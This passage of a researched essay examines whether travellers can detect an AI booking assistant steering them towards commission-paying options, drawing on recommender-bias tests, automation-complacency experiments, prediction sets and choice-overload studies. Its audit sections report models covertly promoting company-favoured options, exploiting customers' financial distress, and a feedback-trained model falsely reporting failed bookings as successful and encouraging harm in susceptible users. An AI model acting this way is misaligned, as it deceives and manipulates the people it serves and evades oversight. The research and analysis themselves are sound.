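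The chance of missing a biased recommender falls exponentially as γ times the number of users increases. This guarantee holds if there are no more ads than rounds, most of the ads are unsuitable for most users, and γ is well above log *m* divided by the number of users. With 9,259 films, log *m* is about 9, so a single user would need γ to be well above 9, which is impossible because γ is a probability. With 100 users, γ has to be well above 0.09. These figures are only a rough guide because the theorem describes very large catalogues, but they show why users have to pool their feedback.

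The simulations used ratings of phones and accessories from Amazon and of films from Netflix and MovieLens. Each user had rated only a few items, so Krishnasamy and colleagues filled in the missing ratings with an algorithm and treated the completed set as the true ratings. Seventy users were enough to detect the bias reliably at the lower threshold, and 100 at the higher. The test detected a pool of eight ads within eight rounds at the lower threshold and within 15 at the higher.

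The best cutoff for the simple test of average satisfaction worked when the recommender picked random items 10% of the time. At 20%, the same cutoff wrongly flagged an objective recommender as biased. BiAD had almost no false alarms at any level of random picking.

Detection was harder when the recommender chose ads to suit each user. As the pool of ads grew, the recommender could more easily find one that each user would like, and even the lower threshold worked only up to about 25 ads. The test also needed a large enough catalogue, with at least 1,500 items when eight ads made up 35% of recommendations.

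That last requirement makes BiAD hard to use for flights. Two travellers rarely want the same seat on the same day, so they would have to pool complaints by airline, and a route may have only ten airlines. Hotels in a large city would be a better fit. Krishnasamy and colleagues also suggest using it for search engines and doctors' prescriptions. For prescriptions, a watchdog would look for a few expensive or ineffective drugs that doctors keep prescribing when better ones are available.

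The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful for AI assistants than for the recommenders of 2015. If millions of people use the same model and it misreads one hotel chain's cancellation terms, they may all get the same bad recommendation. BiAD would then raise an alarm even though nobody had paid to influence the recommendation. The users would have found a systematic fault worth reporting, but they couldn't conclude that it was advertising.

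### Audits that make their own requests

Researchers who audit online services often set up their own comparisons instead of waiting for complaints. For *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues had more than 300 people run the same searches on 16 shopping and travel sites. Results could differ even without personalisation, because stock had changed or searches had reached different data centres. To measure this noise, the researchers also ran identically configured twin accounts. They counted a difference as personalisation only if it exceeded the difference between the twins.

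The researchers found that Expedia and Hotels.com were steering some users towards more expensive hotels as part of experiments on the sites. Comparing twin accounts showed how common personalisation was overall, but not whether any one difference was personalisation or noise. A traveller with a single suspicious hotel list can't tell either, and has no twin account to compare it with.

Audits of AI assistants can gather far more evidence than any single customer could. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran 113,472 trials on seven models to measure how strongly sellers' badges and endorsements influence AI shoppers, and expressed the effect in money.

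Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied assistants that companies put on their own websites. They asked each of 15 models to choose between two options 20 times, with no commercial instructions. They kept the cases in which a model clearly favored one option, then instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer with very little money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times, until the airline's instructions told it to promote the voucher.

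Nine open-source models promoted the chosen option in 13.9% of replies without an instruction to do so and 54.1% with one. When the instruction also told them to hide the goal, the rate was 26.2%. At these average rates, an auditor would need fewer than ten replies to detect the open instruction and about 59 to detect the hidden one. But the auditor would have to know the 13.9% baseline, which a customer can't measure because they can't remove the instructions from the airline's assistant.

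### Steering that escapes

Pooling works best when an assistant treats many users badly in the same way. If it steers each traveller towards a different hotel, no hotel gets many complaints. An assistant can also single out particular people. Jiang and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 models used a customer's distress or money worries as a reason to take the promoted option. In the open-source models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of such replies by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no issue. If one customer in ten mentions money trouble, the rate across all customers rises by only about one point, so an auditor would have to compare the customers who mentioned it with those who didn't.

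When instructions were hidden, detectors that Jiang and colleagues had trained on openly instructed models could still identify replies that exploited the customer's situation, but they were much worse at telling whether the company had asked for the promotion or the model had made it unprompted. Given one reply of each kind, they ranked the pair correctly only 53% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on several styles of instruction, including hidden ones, raised this to 84% for models the detectors hadn't seen.

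Users' feedback may be unreliable. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn good ratings from simulated users. When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded, because the users couldn't see the error and rated the false report highly. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who would reward it, even when they made up only 2% of users, and to behave normally with the rest. If 100 people pooled their feedback, two would be affected in this way, and both would report that they were satisfied.

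Bias is also hard to tell from error in rare decisions, because few people choose a mortgage or have spinal surgery 15 times. One assistant that Jiang and colleagues tested talked a customer out of getting a second opinion before spinal surgery, and that customer may never face the choice again. Pooling decisions from many people could help if they all had to choose between the same options, but the results of a mortgage or an operation may take years to appear. Ordinary bookings can't be used to check for bias in rare decisions, since an assistant can be scrupulous about train tickets and still steer people on mortgages.

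Complaints also fail to reveal steering towards things people like. Krishnasamy and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish ads from genuine recommendations if every ad suits its user. Such steering may be common. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which chatbots persuaded people to choose sponsored e-books. When offered a dollar in place of the book, these people were not significantly less likely to keep the book than those who had chosen from a search page. Dissatisfaction would therefore be a weak sign of the steering, though the result doesn't prove that people got the book they would have wanted on reflection.

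Comparing alternatives can reveal some of this. A traveller who is happy with the £140 flight may still prefer the £95 one on seeing it. The comparison is less useful if the assistant has already influenced what the traveller is looking for. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that an accurate and balanced answer can still steer someone, and that detecting this requires an estimate of what they would have done without it. For example, an assistant might truthfully mention that morning arrivals leave more time for sightseeing. If the traveller then asks for morning flights, and the airline that pays the commission runs most of them, even a complete list of morning flights won't show that the assistant steered the traveller towards that airline.

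## Do people miss more failures when automation makes the decision?

The estimate that 15 bookings can reveal steering assumes that the traveller checks every pick carefully. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people keep up this kind of checking, mostly by studying pilots, control-room operators and students playing those roles.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching a machine that almost never fails is dull, and people do it badly. Taking over requires skills that the person has stopped practising. A more reliable machine can make both problems worse, since it gives the person less to notice and less to do.

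Later experiments measured both jobs, watching and taking over, and the results for one don't always hold for the other.

### Divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple PC flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its reliability stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

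After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. The constant routine was consistently poor in some cases, so complacency may depend on predictability as well as on a good record.

When participants had nothing to do but monitor the automation, they caught failures very efficiently, whatever its pattern of reliability. They could evidently recognise a failure when they were looking for one. This is discouraging for the traveller, who uses an assistant partly to be free to do other things.

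*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. People with several tasks attend to the ones that seem to need it, so they give little attention to a task that a machine has been doing well. Similarly, once an aid has given an answer, its user may look at less of the other evidence, or look at it without taking it in. Researchers had previously treated automation bias as a fault in weighing evidence, in which users took in all the evidence but gave the machine's answer too much weight.

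The review distinguishes errors of *omission*, where people fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them, from errors of *commission*, where they follow wrong advice. A traveller makes the first kind of error by overlooking a strike that the assistant never mentioned, and the second by accepting a bad flight it suggested. Parasuraman and Manzey report that both experts and beginners are susceptible, as are both teams and individuals. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

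### Breakdowns at different degrees of automation

None of this shows that people do worse when a machine takes over more of the job. Researchers call that idea the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. On this view, more automation should help more while it works and hurt more when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They cite a meta-analysis that most of them published in 2014, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

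Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis worked with ranks. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated. They also ranked the versions by how well people did with them, and gave two versions the same rank if the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. They then calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau:

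*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P*₁*P*₂)

Here *C* counts the pairs of versions in which people did better with the more automated one, and *D* counts the pairs in which they did worse. *P*₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and *P*₂ is the number that differ in results. Suppose an experiment compares three versions, and people do equally well with the two less automated ones and worse with the most automated one. Then *C* is 0, *D* is 2, *P*₁ is 3 and *P*₂ is 2, so *τ* is −2/√6, or −0.82.

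| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average *τ* with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. Some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, also counted as signs of poor awareness. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. The average effect was only just statistically significant.

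Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. A flight assistant crosses this line when it goes from warning that an airline often cancels to recommending a particular flight. In these six, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to breakdowns once a machine selects actions for them, perhaps because choosing for themselves keeps them aware of the situation.

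This would be important evidence about single picks, but the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, which scored −1 and −0.82. Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch ran both. The other four experiments have no result for performance after a complete breakdown. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so an experiment in which people did slightly but significantly worse scores the same as one in which they failed completely.

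### Following a wrong diagnosis

The −0.82 comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). In the first of its two experiments, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, they had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and keep conditions stable while it took effect.

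Fourteen students did all this by hand. Three other groups of 14 each had a different aid. The first aid named the fault, and the second also listed what to do about it. The third named the fault and the remedy, then did everything itself once the student confirmed. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks, and the three groups had their aids in the blocks between.

In the last block, students who had used either of the first two aids kept the oxygen level steadier than they had at the start, presumably because they had more practice. Students who had used the third aid, which carried out the actions, did slightly worse than at the start, though their ability to diagnose faults didn't suffer. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence for this loss as weak. The loss also doesn't fit the boundary proposed in the meta-analysis, because students with the second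 aid, which selected the actions but didn't carry them out, showed no such loss.

The fourth block, when each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, was a closer test of the traveller's problem. The researchers had warned the students that the aids were not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. The students could see the readings that contradicted the diagnosis with a few mouse clicks. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid ordered the wrong repair, while 13 of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly.

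The students with aids almost never rejected a correct diagnosis, so their false-alarm rate was close to zero. Their problem was misses, where they accepted a wrong diagnosis.

The degree of automation made no clear difference to these misses. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only named the fault, seven when it also recommended actions, and five when it also acted. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Detecting a true rise from five in 14 to seven in 14 would require nearly 150 students per group, by the same standards as for the bookings.

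Students with the most automated aid did check less carefully. They took about 21 seconds to order the correct repair, compared with 28 for the other two groups. On the hardest faults, where a proper check meant testing the system as well as reading it, they also skipped more of the tests.

Still, skipped checks explain fewer than half of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, a failure Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

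To examine these errors more closely, their second experiment gave 88 students the most automated aid, and 11 followed the wrong diagnosis it gave at the end. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Six of the 11 hadn't checked all the readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't report them correctly, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't clearly explain why.

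This supports the attentional account and is also a problem for anyone who relies on records of user oversight. A log would show that those four students checked the diagnosis thoroughly. A traveller who opens the full list of fares before approving each pick leaves a similar record, whether or not they notice the £95 flight.

The second experiment gives less support to the idea that complacency builds up with every success. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 followed it after 20 correct ones. Having seen the aid fail mattered more. Only two of the 44 students who had seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. But these students used the aid for at most a couple of hours, and habits at work or at home take months to form.

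### One recommendation or more information

Manzey and colleagues describe two other experiments that did find that wrong advice does more damage when the aid makes more of the decision. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested airline pilots in a simulator as ice formed on their aircraft. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when it was right, but worse when it was wrong, often because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Errors reduced performance more when the aid also recommended a response.

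In a simulated military command task, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared an aid that organised information with three that supported the decision to different extents. Wrong advice made people's decisions least accurate when the aid recommended a specific option as the best. Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to comparing a menu of options with a single pick.

An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), with an earlier version of the space capsule, suggests the opposite. One aid waited for the user to act on its advice, and the other acted by itself unless the user vetoed it. People with the veto aid spent more time checking and coped better when the automation later failed completely. However, the veto aid allowed a fixed time for objections, so its users gained nothing by hurrying, while users of the other aid could finish sooner by agreeing quickly. A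 flight assistant that books at six o'clock unless the traveller objects might also encourage checking, if the traveller is at the screen.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also complicates the case against automated decisions. Its simulation had 30 people work with a computer and varied how they shared four jobs: monitoring the task, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Participants had better situation awareness and a lighter workload when the computer did the selecting. Much like the students in the capsule, they recovered poorly from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions.

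A possible explanation is that people who don't have to choose may have more attention left for monitoring. An assistant that picks the flight could leave the traveller more time to read the ticket's conditions. But in these experiments, awareness usually means knowing the state of the task. A traveller can know when a flight leaves and what it costs without knowing why the assistant preferred it.

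### Experts at work

Engineering students in a two-day experiment may behave differently from people who have done a job for years. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. The lumberjack effect hardly appears in those four. For air traffic controllers, the degree of automation was unrelated to any measure, including performance after a breakdown. In another experiment, military staff performed worse with more automation even while it was working, the opposite of the predicted benefit.

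Only the controllers' experiment included a complete breakdown, so the four experiments provide little evidence either way about what happens when automation stops. The experiment with pilots in icing conditions was also one of the four, but the meta-analysis included only the pilots' routine performance. The breakdown figures therefore leave out their trouble with wrong advice, even though they were professionals in a realistic simulator.

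Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that degrees of automation are a useful concept for complex work. They cite a report on aircraft automation which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels and later dropped them, because pilots can turn on the autopilot's features in many combinations. A flight-booking assistant could be just as hard to assign to one level if it searched without supervision, asked about every layover and paid automatically.

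*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator. A computerised system guided the operators through test procedures with no automation or one of three degrees of it. During the tests, a valve failed to close. With more automation, the operators handled the failure no worse and had better situation awareness.

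Wickens and colleagues raise five objections to this study:

- The valve failed, but the computerised system went on working. An aid that works ought to help with a fault in the plant, and more help might well be better.
- The measure of awareness asked which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch with more automation.
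- With only eight crews in each arrangement, the study could easily have missed a real effect.
- It didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test a trade-off between routine performance and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and stood by their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open for complex work, which seems fair. Their first objection matters most here, because operators who cope well with a jammed valve, helped by a system that is working properly, haven't shown that they would notice if the system itself misled them.

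### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, so their mistakes can be very plausible. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, tested whether doctors would catch such mistakes. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received correct suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors.

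About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. According to Patel, who covered the trial in a newsletter, the errors affected three of the six cases. The doctors who received them averaged 73.3%, and the others 84.9%. If those three cases account for the whole gap of 11.6 percentage points, the errors lowered scores on them by about 23 points.

Patel attributes the lower score to AI exposure, but both groups had access to ChatGPT. The trial shows that doctors did worse with partly wrong advice than with correct advice, and some of that gap may exist because the correct advice helped. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the help from correct advice from the harm of wrong advice, as the students working by hand did in the capsule experiment.

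*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

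The result suggests that a warning about a particular case can direct attention to where it is needed, but this depends on the other models detecting the error. They would be less likely to help when an assistant recommends a flight to favour a sponsor, because every detail of the recommendation could be accurate.

Neither trial varied how much of the decision ChatGPT made, so the results don't show whether doctors would have missed more errors if it had made the decision itself. Doctors in both trials could accept, change or ignore every suggestion, which means people can miss errors even while they are formally in charge.

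### When nothing breaks

The correlations of −0.34 and −0.90 concern taking over after a breakdown, which is a different task from noticing that a working system serves ends other than the user's. A traveller knows at once when a flight assistant stops working, and then has to remember how to book a flight. But if the assistant favours an airline that pays a commission, it still produces tickets, so the traveller may see no reason to take over. Even someone very good at booking by hand could fail to suspect the bias.

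The experiments with wrong advice are more relevant because the aid in them also seems to be working and the user has to check it. But unlike a traveller, the students in the capsule had trained for hours and passed a test on the faults, most of which they could identify from a few readings. A student who opened the right readings and paid attention could establish that the diagnosis was wrong, whereas a traveller who finds a better flight has only weak evidence of misalignment.

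The students also got feedback, because the warning light in the capsule stayed red after a wrong repair. Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. A traveller who accepts a flight the assistant steered them towards gets no such signal, and the flight may well leave on time at the price shown, so they may never see a failure obvious enough to make them more careful.

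None of these experiments tested an aid that worked well but favoured something people didn't want, so they can't show whether a single pick makes misalignment harder to notice than a menu does. They do show that people can miss evidence they have been shown, so the earlier estimate of 15 bookings looks optimistic. In the first capsule experiment, 24 of the 42 students with an aid (57%) caught its error. If travellers recognised the same share of the better flights that the assistant passed over because of steering, they would need about 41 bookings to detect the steering, even if all of those flights were on the menu.

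## Do shorter lists help people choose, and what do they hide?

Some of the students in the space capsule opened evidence and then overlooked it. If travellers make similarly poor use of a long list of fares, they lose less with a shorter one than it seems, and it may help them choose.

### Choice overload

*Choice overload* is the idea that extra options can make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they pick. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect close to zero. But the results varied widely. Some experiments found strong overload, while in others people chose more readily or were happier when they had more options.

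Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, did find a significant overall effect after allowing for differences between experiments, such as how hard the task was and how unsure people were of what they wanted. The two findings may be compatible, because an average near zero can result from overload in some settings and a benefit from variety in others. A traveller who knows they would pay £30 not to get up at four can probably choose among ten fares quickly, while someone choosing health insurance for the first time may put the decision off.

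There may also be a best length somewhere in the middle. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment with 1.6 million online shoppers. As the list of recommended products grew, shoppers first became more likely to buy something from it, then less likely.

In an experiment on film recommendations, choosing from the top 20 took more effort than choosing from the top five, which made the choice harder and left people less satisfied. People saw a list of titles and had to move the cursor over a title to see its poster and description, which let the researchers measure their effort. Martijn Willemsen, whose research group ran the experiment, summarises the result in a seminar report, *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023). The group has studied choice overload in film recommendations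 since *Understanding choice overload in recommender systems* (Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues, 2010).

In *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction*, Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg (2016) found that small, diverse lists satisfied people as much as standard lists of top recommendations and took less effort. Variety could also make a shortlist more informative. A traveller shown three fares between £135 and £145 can't tell from them that cheaper ones exist, whereas an early, a middle and a late flight show roughly how much more it costs to leave later. However, an assistant can vary the departure times and prices and still choose all three flights from the airline that pays a commission.

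Most of this research measures how people feel about choosing. Chernev and colleagues treat satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching to another option as interchangeable measures of overload. None of these measures shows whether people picked the option that suited them best or would have noticed a bias in the list. A traveller could find a biased shortlist just as easy to choose from as an unbiased one.

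### Sets that usually contain the right answer

Some researchers have tested whether shorter lists make people's decisions more accurate. They use *prediction sets*, which are shortlists with a chosen probability of containing the right answer. The usual way to build them, *conformal prediction*, starts with a classifier, a program that gives each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. It then works as follows:

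1. The designers collect *m* cases whose right answers they know. For each case, they subtract the classifier's score for the right answer from 1. A large result means that the classifier did badly.
2. They choose α, the share of future cases in which they will accept a set that lacks the right answer.
3. They sort the *m* results from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
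4. For a new case, the system keeps every answer for which 1 minus the score is no greater than the cutoff.

Suppose the designers have 99 labelled photographs and set α to 0.1. The cutoff is then the 90th smallest result. If that is 0.85, the system keeps every answer with a score of at least 0.15. For a blurry photograph that the classifier scores as 0.55 cat, 0.30 dog and 0.10 bear, the set is cat and dog. About 90% of sets will contain the right answer, as long as the new photographs resemble the labelled ones. A smaller α makes the sets more reliable but longer, which leaves the person with a harder choice.

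*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested such prediction sets on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 guesses about what was in distorted photographs. There were 16 possible answers, including bear, bicycle and oven. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time.

In the strict version of the system, people had to choose an answer from the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let them give an answer from outside it. People using the strict version were more accurate at every competitive value of α, even though only the lenient version let them answer correctly when the set left out the right answer.

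Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by counting two kinds of case in the lenient version. People more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one than gave the right answer when the set lacked it. The explanation is incomplete because the count of wrong answers seems to include people who picked a wrong answer from inside the set, which the strict version also allows. But the main comparison doesn't depend on this explanation, and it shows that letting people answer from outside the set did more harm than good on this task.

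### Narrowing a series of decisions

Unlike judging a photograph, many tasks involve a series of decisions, each affecting the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested the same approach on a game about fighting a wildfire. Players tried to save as many tiles as possible on a grid of 100 forest tiles. At each step, they put out the fire on one burning tile, and the other fires could spread to neighbouring tiles.

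An AI agent trained to play the game scored every burning tile. The system rescaled the scores so that the best tile got 1 and the worst got 0, then let the player choose among the tiles whose scores were within ε of the best. It also gave every tile except the best a small random boost, which helped the researchers search for a good value of ε. The player's options range from almost no choice when ε is 0, where the AI in effect plays alone, to any burning tile when ε is 1.

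The researchers recruited 1,600 people, who each played ten games. Players choosing from the AI's shortlist did best when ε was around 0.1. They then lost 29.65% fewer tiles than people playing without help, and 2.31% fewer than the AI playing alone.

Most of the gain therefore came from the AI, and human judgement added a little. This is still notable because people playing alone did much worse than the AI. The 2.31% may be slightly too high, because it comes from the best of many values of ε that the researchers tried. Both experiments also used a single artificial task.

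### Whose goal the set serves

In both experiments, the researchers built the sets to serve the participants' goal. Everyone agreed on what counted as success, either a correct label or a saved tile, and the researchers could check the results against it. The traveller's assistant may have a different goal, such as earning the commission.

The mathematics of prediction sets would not reveal this. Suppose a company builds a shortlisting system from past bookings and treats the flight each customer bought as the right answer. If those customers chose from shortlists that left out cheap fares, no cheap fare counts as right. The company could truthfully promise that 90% of its shortlists contain the "right" flight, but this would mean only that they contain the kind of flight people buy from steered shortlists.

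Misalignment also weakens the case for restricting people to the options an assistant selects. Choosing something else is usually a mistake when those options serve the person's own goal, but it may be the only way to get what they want when the options serve someone else's.

Rejections can also reveal misalignment, as complaints can, if travellers reject more shortlists from a misaligned assistant than from an aligned one. If travellers can't reject a shortlist, the rejection rate is zero for both assistants, and collecting more shortlists won't help tell them apart. The record then shows only that travellers picked something from every list, which can be mistaken for approval.

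People who choose an option outside the set can be wrong and still provide useful evidence. In the photograph experiment, the "Other" option lowered accuracy overall, so many individual objections were probably mistaken, but a sudden rise in objections could still show that the sets had got worse. A strict system could keep some of this evidence by letting people report that nothing in the set looked right before making them choose from it. They would still benefit from the restriction when the set was good.

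An assistant can also restrict what people choose without hiding the alternatives. In the wildfire game, the burning tiles that players couldn't choose stayed on the map in faded colours. A player who thought the AI had ruled out the most dangerous fire could see that fire and watch it spread. A flight assistant could grey out the seven fares it advises against, although a traveller would presumably expect to be able to buy them.

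### Popular choices

A restricted list can change what people end up with even if none of its options are bad. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, studied what happens to people's tastes when an AI agent makes many small choices for them. They measured *distinctiveness*, or how unusual a person's choices are compared with other people's, and *diversity*, or how varied one person's choices are.

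Their first study used records from 1,000 American Facebook users. The researchers took pairs of pages that a user had followed and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose one from each pair. They tested a generic agent, which was given no information about the user, and a personalised agent, which was given the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked a page from each pair at random.

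Both agents favoured popular pages. The personalised agent reduced distinctiveness less than the generic one did (0.08 standard deviations compared with 0.21), but it narrowed the range of topics more (0.31 compared with 0.21).

In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, which listed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents running on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, then picked the same number of items for each person. The personalised agent worked from a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how the agents' choices differed, in standard deviations, from people's own.

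| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Diversity of topics | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Dissimilarity of the items chosen | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Personalisation therefore helps by finding less obvious films for each person, but hurts because those films tend to resemble one another. A generic agent gives everyone much the same popular films, though of several kinds.

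Both losses grew when the agents chose items one at a time instead of all together, and also when personalised agents relied on the person's earlier choices in the same catalogue. An assistant that books each trip separately, based on past trips, would do both. But agents with those earlier choices better reflected which people had unusual or varied tastes to begin with.

The second study also showed some people the catalogue in random order and others in an order ChatGPT chose, with or without information about them. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Sorting the full catalogue seems to have influenced choices much less than letting an agent pick from it, at least when people were willing to browse 150 items. The study didn't test what happens when an agent cuts the catalogue to a few items and the person chooses from those.

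Matz and colleagues didn't ask people whether, on reflection, they would have wanted the agents' choices, so these shifts may or may not be misalignment. Either way, they would be hard for a user to notice. In the Facebook study, the user had already followed both pages in every pair, so no single choice would have looked wrong. The shift towards popular pages is visible only across dozens of choices, and only to someone who knows what other people chose.

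### When an accurate shortlist misleads

A shortlist can do harm even when the assistant knows exactly what the user wants and ranks every option correctly. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows this with an economic model of a market with three products of high, middle and low quality. An online shop sells two of them, and customers don't normally come across the third.

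The shop can add AI in two ways. An assistant looks at all three products and shows each customer the best two for them. An agent picks the best one, and the customer only approves or declines the purchase.

A customer values a product at *θq* − *p*, where *q* is its quality, *p* is its price, and *θ* is how much the customer will pay for quality. When people compare two products themselves, however, they give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out. In the model, this is the one on which the products differ more in proportion. If price stands out, the customer compares the products by

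*δθq* − *p*

where *δ* is between 0.5 and 1. A smaller *δ* means that the customer discounts quality more heavily.

The Lisbon flights can show what goes wrong. In this invented example, the late flight is worth £260 to the traveller, the middle one £235 and the early one £180, and *δ* is 0.6. Without AI, the traveller sees only the late flight at £140 and the early one at £95. With the assistant, the middle flight also competes, at £120, and the other two each become £2 cheaper. The assistant correctly shows the best two, late and middle.

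| Shortlist | Flight | Price | True benefit | Benefit as it seems to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Late | £140 | £120 | £16 |
| Without AI | Early | £95 | £85 | £13 |
| With the assistant | Late | £138 | £122 | £18 |
| With the assistant | Middle | £120 | £115 | £21 |

Price stands out in both pairs. Without AI, the traveller rightly chooses the late flight. With the assistant, the late flight is still on the list and costs less than it did, but the traveller switches to the middle flight and ends up £5 worse off than before.

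This happens because the late flight looks like better value beside the early one than beside the middle one. This traveller will pay at most 60p for each extra pound of benefit. The late flight costs £45 more than the early flight and is worth £80 more, which works out at 56p per extra pound of benefit. It costs £18 more than the middle flight and is worth £25 more, which works out at 72p.

Guo and colleagues call this an *alignment paradox*. Both lists have two items, so the harm comes from which flights are on the list, not how many. Access to more options isn't always safer either, since this traveller did better before they knew the middle flight existed. Shops have long known that one product can change how another looks. Guo and colleagues cite Williams-Sonoma, which sold more of its existing bread maker after introducing a larger, more expensive one.

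The agent avoids this mistake by choosing the late flight for £138. At any given prices, the agent in the model always leaves the customer at least as well off as before. But sellers change their prices in response. Because the agent gives quality its full weight, the maker of the best product can sometimes charge more, which leaves people who keep buying that product worse off. The agent can also raise prices in some markets, when the seller of the middle product stops competing for thriftier customers and focuses on those who will pay more.

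The paradox also affects only some customers. When the shop sells the high- and low-quality products, as in the flight example, the assistant makes customers as a whole better off wherever the model has a solution. Guo and colleagues don't estimate how many real customers would be worse off.

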